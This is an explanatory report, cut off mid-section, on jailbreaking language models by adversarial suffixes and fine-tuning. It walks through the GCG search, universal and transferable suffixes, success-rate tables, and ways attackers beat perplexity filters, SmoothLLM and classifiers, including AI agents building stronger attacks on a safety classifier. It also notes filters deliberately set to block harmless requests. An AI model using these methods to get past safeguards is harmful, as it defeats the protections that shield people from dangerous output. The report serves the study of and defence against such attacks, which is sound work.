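# Jailbreaks by adversarial suffix and by fine-tuning, and why the usual mitigation is to limit trust

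## What is a jailbreak, and what does it get past?

A jailbreak is a technique for getting an AI language model to do something its developer built safeguards to prevent. Language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train them to decline requests such as those for help with a nerve agent or a bank break-in, and add filters meant to catch what the training misses. Users have been getting past these safeguards since the first months of ChatGPT, at first by phrasing requests in odd ways. Researchers have studied two methods in particular depth: adversarial suffixes, which are strings, found by automated search, that an attacker adds to a request, and fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the model itself.

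### How a model answers and how it refuses

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. From the text so far the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. The probability of a whole answer *y* to a prompt *x* is therefore a product:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

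Each factor depends on the words already written, so the opening of an answer has a lot of influence over the rest of it.

The model's weights, which are numbers learned in training, determine these probabilities. Meta's Llama 70B model is a 140-gigabyte file, with 70 billion weights at two bytes each, as the programmer Simon Willison noted in 2023 from a lecture by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. The same weights hold what the model has learned about chemistry, grammar and polite behavior, and the file has no separate list of facts or rules.

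Developers set a model's weights in stages. Pretraining on an enormous body of text supplies nearly all of the model's knowledge. Developers then train it to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. Refusal training rewards the model for declining, so when a harmful request comes in, the tokens that open a refusal have a high probability and the tokens that open a helpful answer have a low one. The knowledge needed to answer, such as the relevant chemistry, remains in the weights. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* therefore treats "robust refusal training" and the unlearning of harmful knowledge as two separate aims.

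A model can refuse many requests that it is able to carry out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, gives results for test requests for proof-of-concept exploits, which are small programs that show an attacker could use a security flaw. Astra completed 2.4% of these requests under standard access and 92% under Daybreak Blue, a setting for vetted defenders. Some of that gap probably comes from looser filters around the model rather than from the model's own refusals, but in either case the model had the skill under both settings.

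### The safeguards a request meets

Refusal training is only one layer of defense. Companies arrange the other layers differently, but a request to a public model typically reaches them in roughly this order.

An input filter screens the request before or while the model works on it. It is usually a safety classifier, a separate and smaller AI system that sorts text into permitted and forbidden. OpenAI uses two tiers for Astra. A fast classifier flags conversations that touch on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a slower model then sorts the flagged content by type of threat and blocks the worst.

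The next layer is the model's own refusals. OpenAI trains these separately from its classifiers so that the two tend to fail on different inputs, because a second layer adds no protection against a disguise that fools both. The company can also switch Astra to a stricter boundary for accounts that look risky, which makes the model decline many dual-use requests (those that serve both defenders and attackers) that it would otherwise answer.

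An output filter then checks the answer, often while the model is still writing it. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity. If that activity suggests the model is about to produce harmful content, the system pauses the text on the user's screen, runs a separate check on what the model has produced, and either resumes the answer or ends it.

The last layer is account review, which can happen well after the conversation. Automated systems, and in some cases people, review accounts that cross a risk threshold. OpenAI may then monitor the user more closely, restrict the account, or ban it. This can stop a user from making many more attempts, although it comes too late to block answers they have already read.

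All the filters inconvenience ordinary users, because a developer who wants to miss fewer harmful requests has to block some harmless ones that resemble them. Anthropic, which makes Claude, deliberately set the filters for its Claude Fable 5 model to block a wider range of these harmless requests than the filters for its other models do.

### A definition, and a neighbouring attack

*SoK*, a survey of the field (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), formally defines a jailbreak. The attacker starts with a harmful prompt P that the model M would normally refuse, and applies a transformation T to get a new prompt, P′ = T(P). The model then returns an answer, R = M(P′). The jailbreak succeeds if a judge, human or automatic, finds that R fulfils the intent of P. The judge compares R with P rather than P′ because the original request may be unrecognisable in P′.

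Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which are single techniques that work on most harmful requests in a domain. Anthropic is most concerned about those that get detailed, accurate answers to most questions in a field.

People often confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection, but the two differ in who the attacker is and who gets hurt. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who wants a forbidden answer, and the harm falls on other people or on the company whose rules the user has broken. In a prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who plants instructions in a web page, email or document, and the victim is typically the user whose assistant reads it. For example, an assistant summarising a mailbox might come across a message ordering it to forward everything to a stranger. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) finds the same split in the research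 literature, where work on jailbreaks assumes a malicious user and work on prompt injection assumes a malicious third party and a benign user.

Not everyone distinguishes the terms this way. The US standards agency NIST classifies jailbreaking as "direct" prompt injection, which Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", considers a mistake. *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing* (Willison, 2024) reserves "prompt injection" for attacks on applications that combine untrusted text with a developer's trusted instructions, and "jailbreaking" for attacks on the safety measures inside the model. Classifying by structure, as Willison does, gives a different result from classifying by attacker in at least one case, when a customer talks a shop's chatbot out of the shop's instructions. Willison's definition makes this a prompt injection, even though the attacker is the user.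 Classifying by attacker seems more useful when the question is whom a safeguard protects, so from here on "prompt injection" excludes attacks by the user.

The two attacks have a common cause. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of a stranger's web page all reach the model as tokens in one sequence. Zhou and colleagues point out that nothing in current models enforces a boundary between them.

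### The families of attack

Jailbreaks differ in how much access to the model they need, which largely determines who can attempt them. The table is ordered from the least access to the most.

| Family | What the attacker does | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play and persuasion | Wraps the request in a fiction or gives it a respectable purpose, such as research | A chat window |
| Encoded or translated requests | Puts the request into a cipher, an odd format or a language that safety training barely covered | A chat window |
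| Long conversations | Begins with harmless questions and moves towards the forbidden one by small steps | A chat window |
| Prompts written by another model | Has a second language model rewrite the request repeatedly in the light of the target's replies | In practice an API, the interface through which programs send requests |
| Adversarial suffixes | Adds a string that an automated search has found to make compliance more likely | Text access to the target, and usually the weights of some other model to search on |
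| Fine-tuning | Trains the model further, so that its refusals weaken or disappear | A fine-tuning API, which trains a company's model on a customer's data, or the weights themselves |

Most published methods need only the ability to send text and read the replies (black-box access). Xu and colleagues list 34 attacks, of which 25 are black-box, six need full access to a model's weights (white-box access), and three need a stand-in model to work on. Black-box attacks can also be fast. According to Zhou and colleagues, an attacking model can find a working prompt within about twenty queries. Kumari's *Explained*, in the newspaper Business Standard, recounts Microsoft's report that Crescendo, its version of the gradual conversation, could get past filters in fewer than ten exchanges.

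The word "jailbreak" fits fine-tuning less well than it fits the other attacks. Xu and colleagues leave fine-tuning out because they want to study failures that arise from the model's own behaviour, not from outside manipulation. Zhou and colleagues treat it alongside jailbreaks as a breach of the same promise, that the model will follow its provider's policy, and observe that it turns a single violation into a lasting property of the model. After a successful fine-tuning attack, the attacker no longer needs to disguise a prompt to get an answer.

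### Two early explanations

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) gave the most influential account of why jailbreaks work. They proposed two ways safety training can fail and used each to design new attacks. They then tested 30 methods on the leading models of spring 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, and on the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo.

*Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?* attributes some jailbreaks to *competing objectives*. Training pushes a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to be safe, and a prompt can set these goals against one another. One attack in the paper asked the model to open its answer with a phrase of eager agreement. Instruction training rewards the model for following a harmless-looking request like this. Once the phrase is in place, a refusal becomes an improbable continuation, because in ordinary text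 people who have just agreed enthusiastically do not then decline. Under this attack, GPT-4 gave on-topic answers to 22% of the harmful test requests, compared with 6% when the prompt asked for a plain greeting instead.

The set has only 32 requests, so that is a drop from seven to two, and Claude resisted both versions every time. A related test is more convincing. When rules forbade the usual wording of refusals, GPT-4 answered 25% of the requests and Claude answered 16%. With the rules reversed, neither model answered any.

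Wei and colleagues trace the conflict to the training objective. The published method for training OpenAI's models of that period penalizes a model for drifting too far from its pretrained version, so even safety training is a compromise between safety and everything the model learned before, and making the model larger does not remove that compromise.

The other failure, *mismatched generalisation*, happens because pretraining covers far more ground than safety training. A model picks up abilities that no safety example covered, and a request that uses one of them gets an answer instead of a refusal. The paper's clearest example was Base64, a standard way of writing data as a string of letters and digits. Requests in Base64 succeeded 34% of the time on GPT-4 and 38% on Claude. They succeeded only 3% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was less vulnerable mostly because it was less capable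 and could not understand them. The same reasoning counts against simple filters, since a classifier cannot flag a message it cannot decode.

The strongest attacks combined several techniques, and the best combination worked on GPT-4 for 94% of the 32 requests. The researchers also tested the top three attacks on 317 new requests, which they did not look at until they had collected the data. At least one of the three succeeded for 96% of these requests on GPT-4 and 99% on Claude. Claude had apparently been trained against harmful role-play, and every role-play attack on it failed, but at least one other method worked for each of the original 32 requests.

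Both explanations remain hypotheses. Wei and colleagues had no access to the weights or training data of the models they tested, so they could confirm them only indirectly. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls their account prominent but describes the reasons for particular failures as insufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) offers new support for mismatched generalisation by combining techniques that a model resists individually. This evidence may not isolate the cause, because a combined prompt can also increase the pressure on the model to be helpful.

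### What an attack success rate measures

Nearly all of these results are attack success rates, meaning the share of harmful test requests for which an attack gets the model to comply. The rate depends a good deal on how researchers choose to measure it.

Anyone measuring a jailbreak must choose what counts as complying. Wei and colleagues counted any on-topic reply and did not score its quality or accuracy, because they were studying how attacks bypass refusals. They note that the answers often looked informative, but a plausible paragraph about a dangerous procedure may be wrong or may contain no more than an encyclopedia does. The attack can also make the model worse at the task. The testers OpenAI hired for Astra therefore had to establish first how much a jailbreak got the model to do that it would otherwise refuse, and then how much ability the model lost.

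The test set matters just as much. OpenAI ran a fixed collection of adversarial biology prompts against several of its models. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of the prompts in the high-risk group, and its successor Astra refused 97.3%. Attacking models had written those prompts to beat earlier GPT models, so Sol's score is weak evidence of how it handles ordinary traffic. The test also left out the classifiers used with both models in deployment.

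An attacker is also more likely to succeed with more attempts. If an attack works 5% of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Real attempts are not independent, so this figure only illustrates the trend. OpenAI now also reports results by the number of attempts an attacker is allowed. With n attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

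Anthropic has published results of both the loose and the strict kind. Its first Constitutional Classifiers, filters trained on examples generated from written rules, cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that in over 1,700 hours of attempted attacks on the newer version, no attack got answers to all eight target questions in the detail an undefended model would give. That standard is far harder for an attacker to meet. When Anthropic used a similar all-or-nothing test in 2025, Willison objected that a jailbreak which worked on only some of the questions would still have exposed a worrying gap.

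Willison's objection is stronger when one answer is enough to do damage than when the harm takes a long project. OpenAI works on the assumption that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help with many steps to make a biological weapon, so it is less concerned about a single answer that gets past one layer of safeguards. If that assumption holds, a technique could score very well on a list of unconnected questions and still leave its user far from able to make a weapon.

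OpenAI also thinks some universal jailbreaks will likely exist for any model built on deep learning, and aims to make finding them slow and expensive. This report uses *limiting trust*, which is not an established term, to mean leaving an attack possible while reducing what it can reach, who can try it, or what depends on the attack failing. For instance, a company limits trust when it keeps a model's most dangerous skills for vetted users or denies the model access to files it does not need.

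## How are adversarial suffixes found, and do they still work?

To find an adversarial suffix, an attacker adds placeholder tokens after a harmful request and runs a program that changes only those tokens, one at a time, until a model is likely to comply. The resulting suffix usually looks like gibberish. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the search method that most later work builds on. Before that, some researchers had reported that they could not produce reliable attacks by automatic search.

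GCG needs white-box access, so someone who wants to attack ChatGPT or Claude has to run the search on an open-weight model and hope the suffix transfers. A suffix that works very well on the open-weight model can still be useless against a commercial one.

### What the search minimises

A search program needs a score for each candidate string. GCG's score, called a loss, is low when the model is likely to begin its answer by agreeing and restating the request. Write *x* for the request, *s* for the suffix and *y\** for that opening. The loss is the negative logarithm of the opening's probability:

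L(s) = −log p(y\* | x, s)

With natural logarithms, the loss is 6.9 when the opening has a probability of 1 in 1,000, 2.3 at 1 in 10, and 0.7 at 1 in 2, and it approaches zero as the opening becomes certain. Every tenfold rise in probability lowers the loss by 2.3. A change that raises the probability from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 therefore counts as progress in the search, although the model would still refuse in practice.

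Every token of the opening has to be likely. If the model gives each token of a ten-token opening a probability of 50%, the whole opening has a probability of about 0.1%. At 90% per token the total is about 35%, and at 99% it is about 90%.

Zou and colleagues considered other targets. One was a complete harmful answer, but a question has many acceptable answers, and a fixed text would fit only one request. Another was a single word of agreement, which had often been enough against models that read images. In text, though, a suffix could contain an instruction to forget the request and do something harmless, and the model would be agreeing to that instead. Having the opening restate the request prevents most such cases. The method then relies on the model continuing as it began, which it usually does because safety training mostly shapes the first few words of an answer.

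### Why text is hard to search

Attacks on image classifiers are older and easier than attacks on language models. A pixel's brightness is a number, so an attacker can compute the gradient, which is the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel value, and change every pixel slightly in the direction that helps the attack. Tokens are discrete, so an attacker can't change one slightly and has to replace it with a different token.

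Trying every possible suffix is infeasible. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V²⁰ possible 20-token suffixes, and if V is 30,000 (a round number for illustration), that figure has 90 digits. Even changing a single token allows 20 × V swaps, or about 600,000, and the only sure way to learn what a swap does is to run the model on it.

GCG uses the gradient to decide which token swaps to test. Each token is represented as a list of V numbers, where V is the vocabulary size, and all are zero except for a one marking the token's place in the vocabulary. The gradient shows how the loss would change if another entry in that list rose slightly above zero. One backward pass through the model, the same computation that training uses, calculates this for every vocabulary token at every position. The results are only rough estimates of a swap's effect, because a real swap replaces one token entirely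 with another, and the slope at the starting point may be a poor guide to the loss after such a large change.

In the 2023 experiments, each step of the search went like this:

1. Compute the slopes, and for each of the 20 positions shortlist the 256 tokens that promise the largest fall in the loss. This gives 5,120 possible swaps.
2. Draw 512 swaps at random from the shortlist.
3. Run the model on each of the 512 altered suffixes and compute its exact loss.
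4. Keep the suffix with the lowest loss and start again from there.

Each step therefore tests about a tenth of the shortlist, which is less than a thousandth of all possible single swaps if V is 30,000. The researchers ran 500 steps, for a total of 256,000 tests, fewer than half the number of swaps available at any one step.

GCG differs slightly from AutoPrompt, which Shin and colleagues published in 2020. Both methods use gradients to shortlist swaps and then test them, but AutoPrompt chooses one position at the start of each step and tries replacements only there, while GCG considers replacements at every position. When Zou and colleagues gave both methods the same number of tests per step, GCG did much better on the harder of their two models.

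### One suffix for many requests

A suffix that works for a single request is of limited use, because the attacker has to repeat the search for the next one. To get a universal suffix, Zou and colleagues added up the losses over many requests *j* and several models *m*:

L(s) = Σₘ Σⱼ −log pₘ(yⱼ\* | xⱼ, s)

Each request has its own opening, but all the requests share the suffix *s*. Because of the logarithm, the sum gives the most weight to the requests whose openings are least likely. Raising the probability of one opening from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 lowers the sum by 4.6, which is more than raising six openings from even odds to certainty would.

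The search adds the gradients in the same way, after limiting their size so that no single request dominates. It starts with one request and adds the next only when the suffix works on all the earlier ones, which gave better results than optimizing for all of them at once. Adding gradients across models is simple only if the models divide text into the same tokens. The researchers used Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of open chat models that meet this condition.

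### What the attack achieved in 2023

Zou and colleagues built AdvBench, a test set of 500 harmful instructions and 500 harmful strings, and used the first 100 of each for attacks on single models. They counted an attack as successful if the model made any reasonable attempt to carry out the instruction or, for strings, produced the exact text.

With a separate suffix for each instruction, GCG succeeded on 99 of 100 instructions against Vicuna-7B, a model trained on conversations with ChatGPT. AutoPrompt succeeded on 95, so Vicuna was an easy target for either method. The gap was wider when the attack had to make Vicuna output an exact string, with GCG succeeding on 88% of strings and AutoPrompt on 25%. On the same test against Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, GCG succeeded on 57% and AutoPrompt on 3%.

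The universal suffixes did even better. The researchers ran the search on 25 instructions and tested the result on 100 new ones. On Llama-2, a single GCG suffix worked for 84% of the new instructions, compared with 35% for AutoPrompt. Suffixes optimized for individual instructions had worked only 56% of the time on the same model. Perhaps a suffix that has to work on 25 instructions exploits something more general, although the universal search also used more computing power.

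The transfer results caused the most alarm. Zou and colleagues made two suffixes using Vicuna models and a third using Vicuna and Guanaco together, then tested them on commercial models with 388 new instructions.

| Attack, success in % | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
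| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| All three joined end to end | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
| At least one of the above works | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

The figure for PaLM-2, a Google model, was scored in a way that favors the attack, because the researchers drew eight answers per request and counted a success if any of them complied.

The several success rates quoted for GPT-4 all come from this paper. Its introduction gives "up to 84%" for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 together, but judging by the table, that figure can only describe GPT-3.5. A later overview gives 53.6% for GPT-4, which does not appear in the table and may come from a different run. The table gives 46.9% for an attacker who tries up to four copied suffixes on each request and needs only one to work. With one suffix the rate was at most 34.5%, and with no suffix GPT-4 complied with 8%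 of the requests.

The 2023 table already showed some signs that transfer might not last. GPT-3.5 was much easier to attack than the newer GPT-4, and Claude 2 was nearly immune. Zou and colleagues suspected this was partly because Vicuna's makers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers, so an attack on Vicuna was to some degree an attack on a copy of GPT-3.5. Claude's chat interface also seemed to screen requests before they reached the model.

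Longer searches did not help either. The suffixes transferred better during the first half of the search. After that, the loss on the source models levelled off and the suffixes began to transfer worse, apparently because they were starting to fit peculiarities of those models.

### Direct attacks since 2023

An attacker who has the weights can still break many open models with GCG, but results reported in 2026 vary greatly between models. *Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) and *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) each tested the attack on five open models with 100 AdvBench requests.

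| Model attacked | Eddoubi and colleagues | Wertheizer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 94% | 77% |
| Vicuna-7B | 91% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45% | not tested |
| Llama-2-7B | 40% | not tested |
| DeepSeek-7B | 11% | not tested |
| Llama-3-8B | not tested | 5% |
| Qwen-1.5-14B | not tested | 3% |
| Phi-3-medium | not tested | 1% |

Wertheizer and colleagues attribute the gap between Llama-3 (5%) and Mistral (77%) to Meta's more thorough safety training. This is plausible, because the two models are about the same size and were attacked with the same search.

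The two results for Vicuna are harder to accept. GCG scored 99% on this model in 2023, but of the two 2026 studies, Eddoubi and colleagues report 91% and Wertheizer and colleagues report 5%. Judging may account for some of the difference. Eddoubi and colleagues asked GPT-4 to judge, whereas Wertheizer and colleagues discard answers that are garbled, repetitive or parrot the suffix, and then look for signs of real compliance. Judging cannot be the only cause, because Wertheizer and colleagues also ran a different implementation of GCG on Vicuna, and their defence cut its success rate by 32 percentage points. The attack must therefore have succeeded at least 32% of the time without the defence. Since results for the same model vary this much, a single GCG figure for a model should carry little weight.

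In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how much the success rate can depend on how answers are judged. Against Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, GCG succeeded 93.3% of the time when any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success. The rate was 62.6% when GPT-4o judged whether the answers were actually harmful.

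By the same stricter standard, Tan and colleagues measured attack success rates of 39.9% on a Llama model with 1 billion weights and 4.0% on OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B, which has 20 billion. They conclude that larger models resist GCG better. The experiment does not isolate size, since the three models come from three companies with different safety training. The search was also short, with 200 steps of 100 tests, or 20,000 in all, against 256,000 in the original work. A larger model may just need a longer search. On requests for harmful code, the rate for GPT-OSS-20B rose to 12.3%.

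Sometimes a suffix stops a model from refusing but doesn't get it to answer the request. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes a universal suffix that had this effect on two Qwen models, of 14 and 32 billion weights, which wrote about Marvel characters and fitness tips instead. Zou and colleagues had tried to prevent this by making the opening of the response restate the request.

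There is good evidence that plain GCG understates what a white-box attacker can do today. In *Claudini* (2026), researchers gave AI agents a library of more than 30 published attacks, most of them descendants of GCG, and had them write and test improved versions without human help. One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, OpenAI's open-weight safety classifier, which the attacks tried to make label dangerous requests as harmless. The best existing method succeeded on 47.5% of 40 test requests about chemical, biological and similar weapons, and the agents' best method succeeded on 80%. This is easier than extracting a full harmful answer, because the classifier only has to output a verdict, so the 80% does not contradict the 4.0% that Tan and colleagues found on a related model. It does suggest that a better search could succeed against a model of this size.

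The agents mostly recombined known tricks and tuned their settings. They also developed some methods on three small models, using meaningless target strings. These methods then reached a 100% attack success rate in a prompt injection test against Meta-SecAlign-70B, which was trained to resist such attacks. The best earlier method, after automatic tuning, reached 82%. The search procedure carried over from the small models, but it still had to run on the large model's weights to find a string that worked.

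### Does a suffix found on one model work on another?

The first large replication had discouraging results for attackers. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) repeated the 2023 procedure and tried the suffixes on 13 open models. They measured how much each suffix raised the rate of harmful answers compared with the request alone, so that the attack wasn't credited with harmful answers the models would have given anyway.

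Suffixes from Vicuna and Guanaco transferred to some models and not to others. On Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B and one version of Starling-7B, the average increase in attack success was zero. Developers had trained these three by preference optimisation, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. Models trained only to imitate examples of good behaviour, including refusals, were far easier to attack, even though they looked safe when given harmful requests without a suffix. Suffixes did not transfer reliably even between the 7-billion and 13-billion versions of Llama-2. Meade and colleagues reproduced the 2023 result on GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They could not rule out that OpenAI had patched its models against these particular suffixes.

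They said that transferable suffixes might exist but that GCG doesn't find them reliably. Huang, Shah and colleagues then found some, as reported in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* (2025). Their method, IRIS, adds a term to the loss that suppresses the model's internal tendency to refuse. Suffixes made on one open model with one harmful request worked 76% of the time on GPT-4o, 66% on the reasoning model o3-mini, and 90% on DeepSeek's reasoning model.

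The two papers' results are compatible. Meade and colleagues averaged over three ordinary GCG suffixes for each source, which shows how a typical suffix performs. An attacker needs only one good suffix, and the attacker in the later study also used a better loss. The 2024 paper therefore didn't show that commercial models were safe from copied suffixes, and some remained vulnerable for at least another year.

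The evidence from 2026 points the other way again, though it comes from a different kind of attack, prompt injection. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) counted an attack as a success if an AI assistant carried out the planted instruction, for instance by sending a message or moving money. They used GCG to generate strings of 15 tokens to go before and after the instruction. They then tried strings that had worked on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, unchanged on seven other models.

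Within the Qwen family, the strings succeeded 22% to 36% of the time on models up to nearly 60 times as large as the original. On GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, they worked less than 2% of the time. Strings meant to work for many tasks did better on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, succeeding 7.7% of the time. The test favoured the attack because it left out every string that had failed on the original model.

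This result may not apply to jailbreaks, because a planted instruction may be nothing like the requests that refusal training covers. Hofer and colleagues also used the ordinary GCG loss, without the addition that made IRIS transfer so well. Still, no jailbreak experiment described here shows a copied suffix working on a commercial model newer than o3-mini.

Researchers have begun to work out what makes transfer likely. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, studied a direction in a model's internal activity associated with refusing. Transfer was more common when the request without the suffix activated this direction less, when the suffix pushed the activity further away from it, and when the suffix also caused large shifts in unrelated directions. Similarity in meaning between requests had little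 effect.

Wertheizer and colleagues compared pairs of models. Within a family, suffixes transferred better between models whose internal representations of harmful requests were more alike, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Between families, the correlation was weakly negative. This similarity therefore explains why suffixes found on Qwen models work on other Qwen models, but not why suffixes occasionally transfer between families.

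Transfer also depends on how well the target model resists attack. In the tests by Eddoubi and colleagues, suffixes from Llama-2 worked on Vicuna for 73% of requests and on Mistral for 59%. These figures count a success if the suffix worked at either the start or the end of the request. No suffix from the other four models worked on Llama-2. A high transfer rate may therefore be due more to a weak target than to an effective suffix.

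In September 2026, CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* summarised an interview with Matt Fredrikson, who heads Gray Swan AI, a company that runs public contests in breaking AI systems. In it he described jailbreaks found on small open-weight models that "transferred straight to frontier systems". The summary gives no model names or dates. Fredrikson co-wrote the 2023 GCG paper, which reported the same kind of transfer, so he may have been describing the field's history. The interview is therefore weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

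### Defences aimed at suffixes

A string of gibberish at the end of a request is easy to notice, and the earliest defences took advantage of this. A perplexity filter measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of n tokens the perplexity is

exp( −(1/n) × Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) )

Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model was choosing between at each point. GCG suffixes score much higher than ordinary prose, so a perplexity filter blocks anything above a threshold. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) still lists easy detection by such filters as the main weakness of GCG suffixes.

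Averaging perplexity over a whole prompt can hide a short suffix behind a long request. If 40 tokens of plain English have a perplexity of 20 and a 20-token suffix has one of 5,000, the whole prompt has a perplexity of only about 126. A filter can avoid this by scoring short stretches of text separately, but it will also tend to block harmless passages that look odd, such as computer code, serial numbers or text in a rare language. The filter takes little compute because it doesn't analyze what the request is about, but for the same reason it doesn't stop a harmful request written in good English.

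In 2023 Robey and colleagues noticed that changing a few characters in an adversarial suffix disables many attacks, and they used this to build a defence called SmoothLLM. It makes several copies of the incoming prompt, changes some characters at random in each, runs the model on all of them and goes with the majority. If each character in a 100-character suffix has a 5% chance of changing, the chance that the suffix survives intact in a given copy is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. A request in ordinary language usually remains readable after the same changes.

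That calculation overstates how well the defence works, because a slightly damaged suffix may still succeed. The defence also multiplies the computation needed for every answer by the number of copies, and random typos can spoil honest requests that depend on exact characters, like a question about a line of code. An attacker who knows about the defence could look for a suffix that works on average over many damaged copies, using the same sum of losses that makes a suffix universal.

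Zou and colleagues had expected defences like these. They pointed out that in computer vision, detectors for adversarial inputs had always failed in the end, because attackers could search for an input that fooled both the detector and the model. With language models, attackers responded by making their prompts readable. AutoDAN, another 2023 method, evolves ordinary-looking prompts with a genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines the variants that score best. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* steers the search towards coherent wording with a diffusion model, which fills in a whole text gradually. A perplexity filter finds little unusual in such text, and random typos do less damage to a prompt that works through its meaning.

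Wertheizer and colleagues try to stop suffixes found on one model from working on another. Their defence, AnchorRep, trains a model further so that its internal representations of harmful requests no longer resemble another model's. They tested five defended models with 2,000 suffixes, 100 from each of 20 models, and suffixes from other models succeeded at most 1.1% of the time on each. Before the defence, the rate was about a third on Mistral but already about 6% or lower on the other four, so only Mistral had much room to improve.

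They also ran five kinds of attack directly on the defended models, which is the harder test. The defence lowered the success rate in 21 of 25 combinations of attack and model and never raised it. But TAP, an attack that rewrites the request in fluent language, still worked 42% of the time against Llama-3, down from 50% without the defence.

### Attacks that write sentences

TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) may be a bigger reason than GCG that suffixes now get less attention. Like other attacks in which a second language model rewrites the prompt, TAP needs only black-box access. A third model scores the target's responses, and TAP drops the weak prompts and generates variations on the strong ones.

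Hofer and colleagues ran TAP and GCG on the same 80 prompt injection tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, attacks designed to work across many tasks succeeded 45.2% of the time with TAP and 24.1% with GCG, even though only GCG had access to the weights. Searching for such an attack took about 2.4 hours with TAP and about 22 with GCG.

Much of TAP's lead came from using GPT-5 to write the attacks. When the researchers replaced it with the smaller GPT-5-mini, TAP's success rate on the same test fell to 10.7%, less than half of GCG's. So the finding holds for an attacker who can get a strong model to cooperate. Some attacking models refused, and a few put a warning in the injection telling the target not to trust it.

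Another of their tests casts doubt on GCG's central idea, which is to use the gradient to shortlist swaps. When the researchers chose the swaps at random and kept everything else the same, the attack worked about 33% of the time on Qwen3-4B, compared with about 25% for the standard version. At least for this task, the gradient-based shortlist didn't help, and the attack succeeded by testing each swap's actual effect. An attacker would still need to see the probabilities that the model assigns to its words, which many commercial services do not fully reveal.

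Fluent attacks also do better against GPT-5, the strongest model in the study, but are still unreliable. TAP succeeded in 4.7% of attempts. Over four independent searches, it broke at least 30% of the tasks once. The corresponding GCG strings, copied from open models, worked less than 1% of the time.

Attacks written by people show a similar pattern. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Gray Swan contest in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to plant instructions in material read by 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several companies. Participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for the next, which probably makes transfer look more automatic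 than it was. The organisers also published 95 attacks that worked on Qwen but not on any closed model. They chose these for release, so the number doesn't measure how often transfer fails.

By September 2026, researchers were transferring the attacking model itself between targets. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) describes a language model trained by reinforcement learning, on tasks of increasing difficulty, to write prompt injections against one frontier model. The researchers then used it on other models without further training, and it exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. A developer can block a suffix once it has circulated and can hide the weights that GCG needs, but neither measure does much against a model that writes a new, readable attack for each target.

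## How does fine-tuning remove a model's safeguards?

Businesses fine-tune models, training them further on a small set of examples, to give them a house style or a specialist skill. They do this with open-weight models or through a company's fine-tuning API. Fine-tuning can also train a model to answer requests it used to refuse. In 2023 researchers did this to GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, for less than $0.20. Harmless examples can weaken refusals too, so a customer may damage a model's safeguards without noticing.

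### What the training changes

Each training example pairs a prompt *x* with the answer *a* that the trainer wants. Training lowers the loss

L(θ) = Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | xᵢ; θ)

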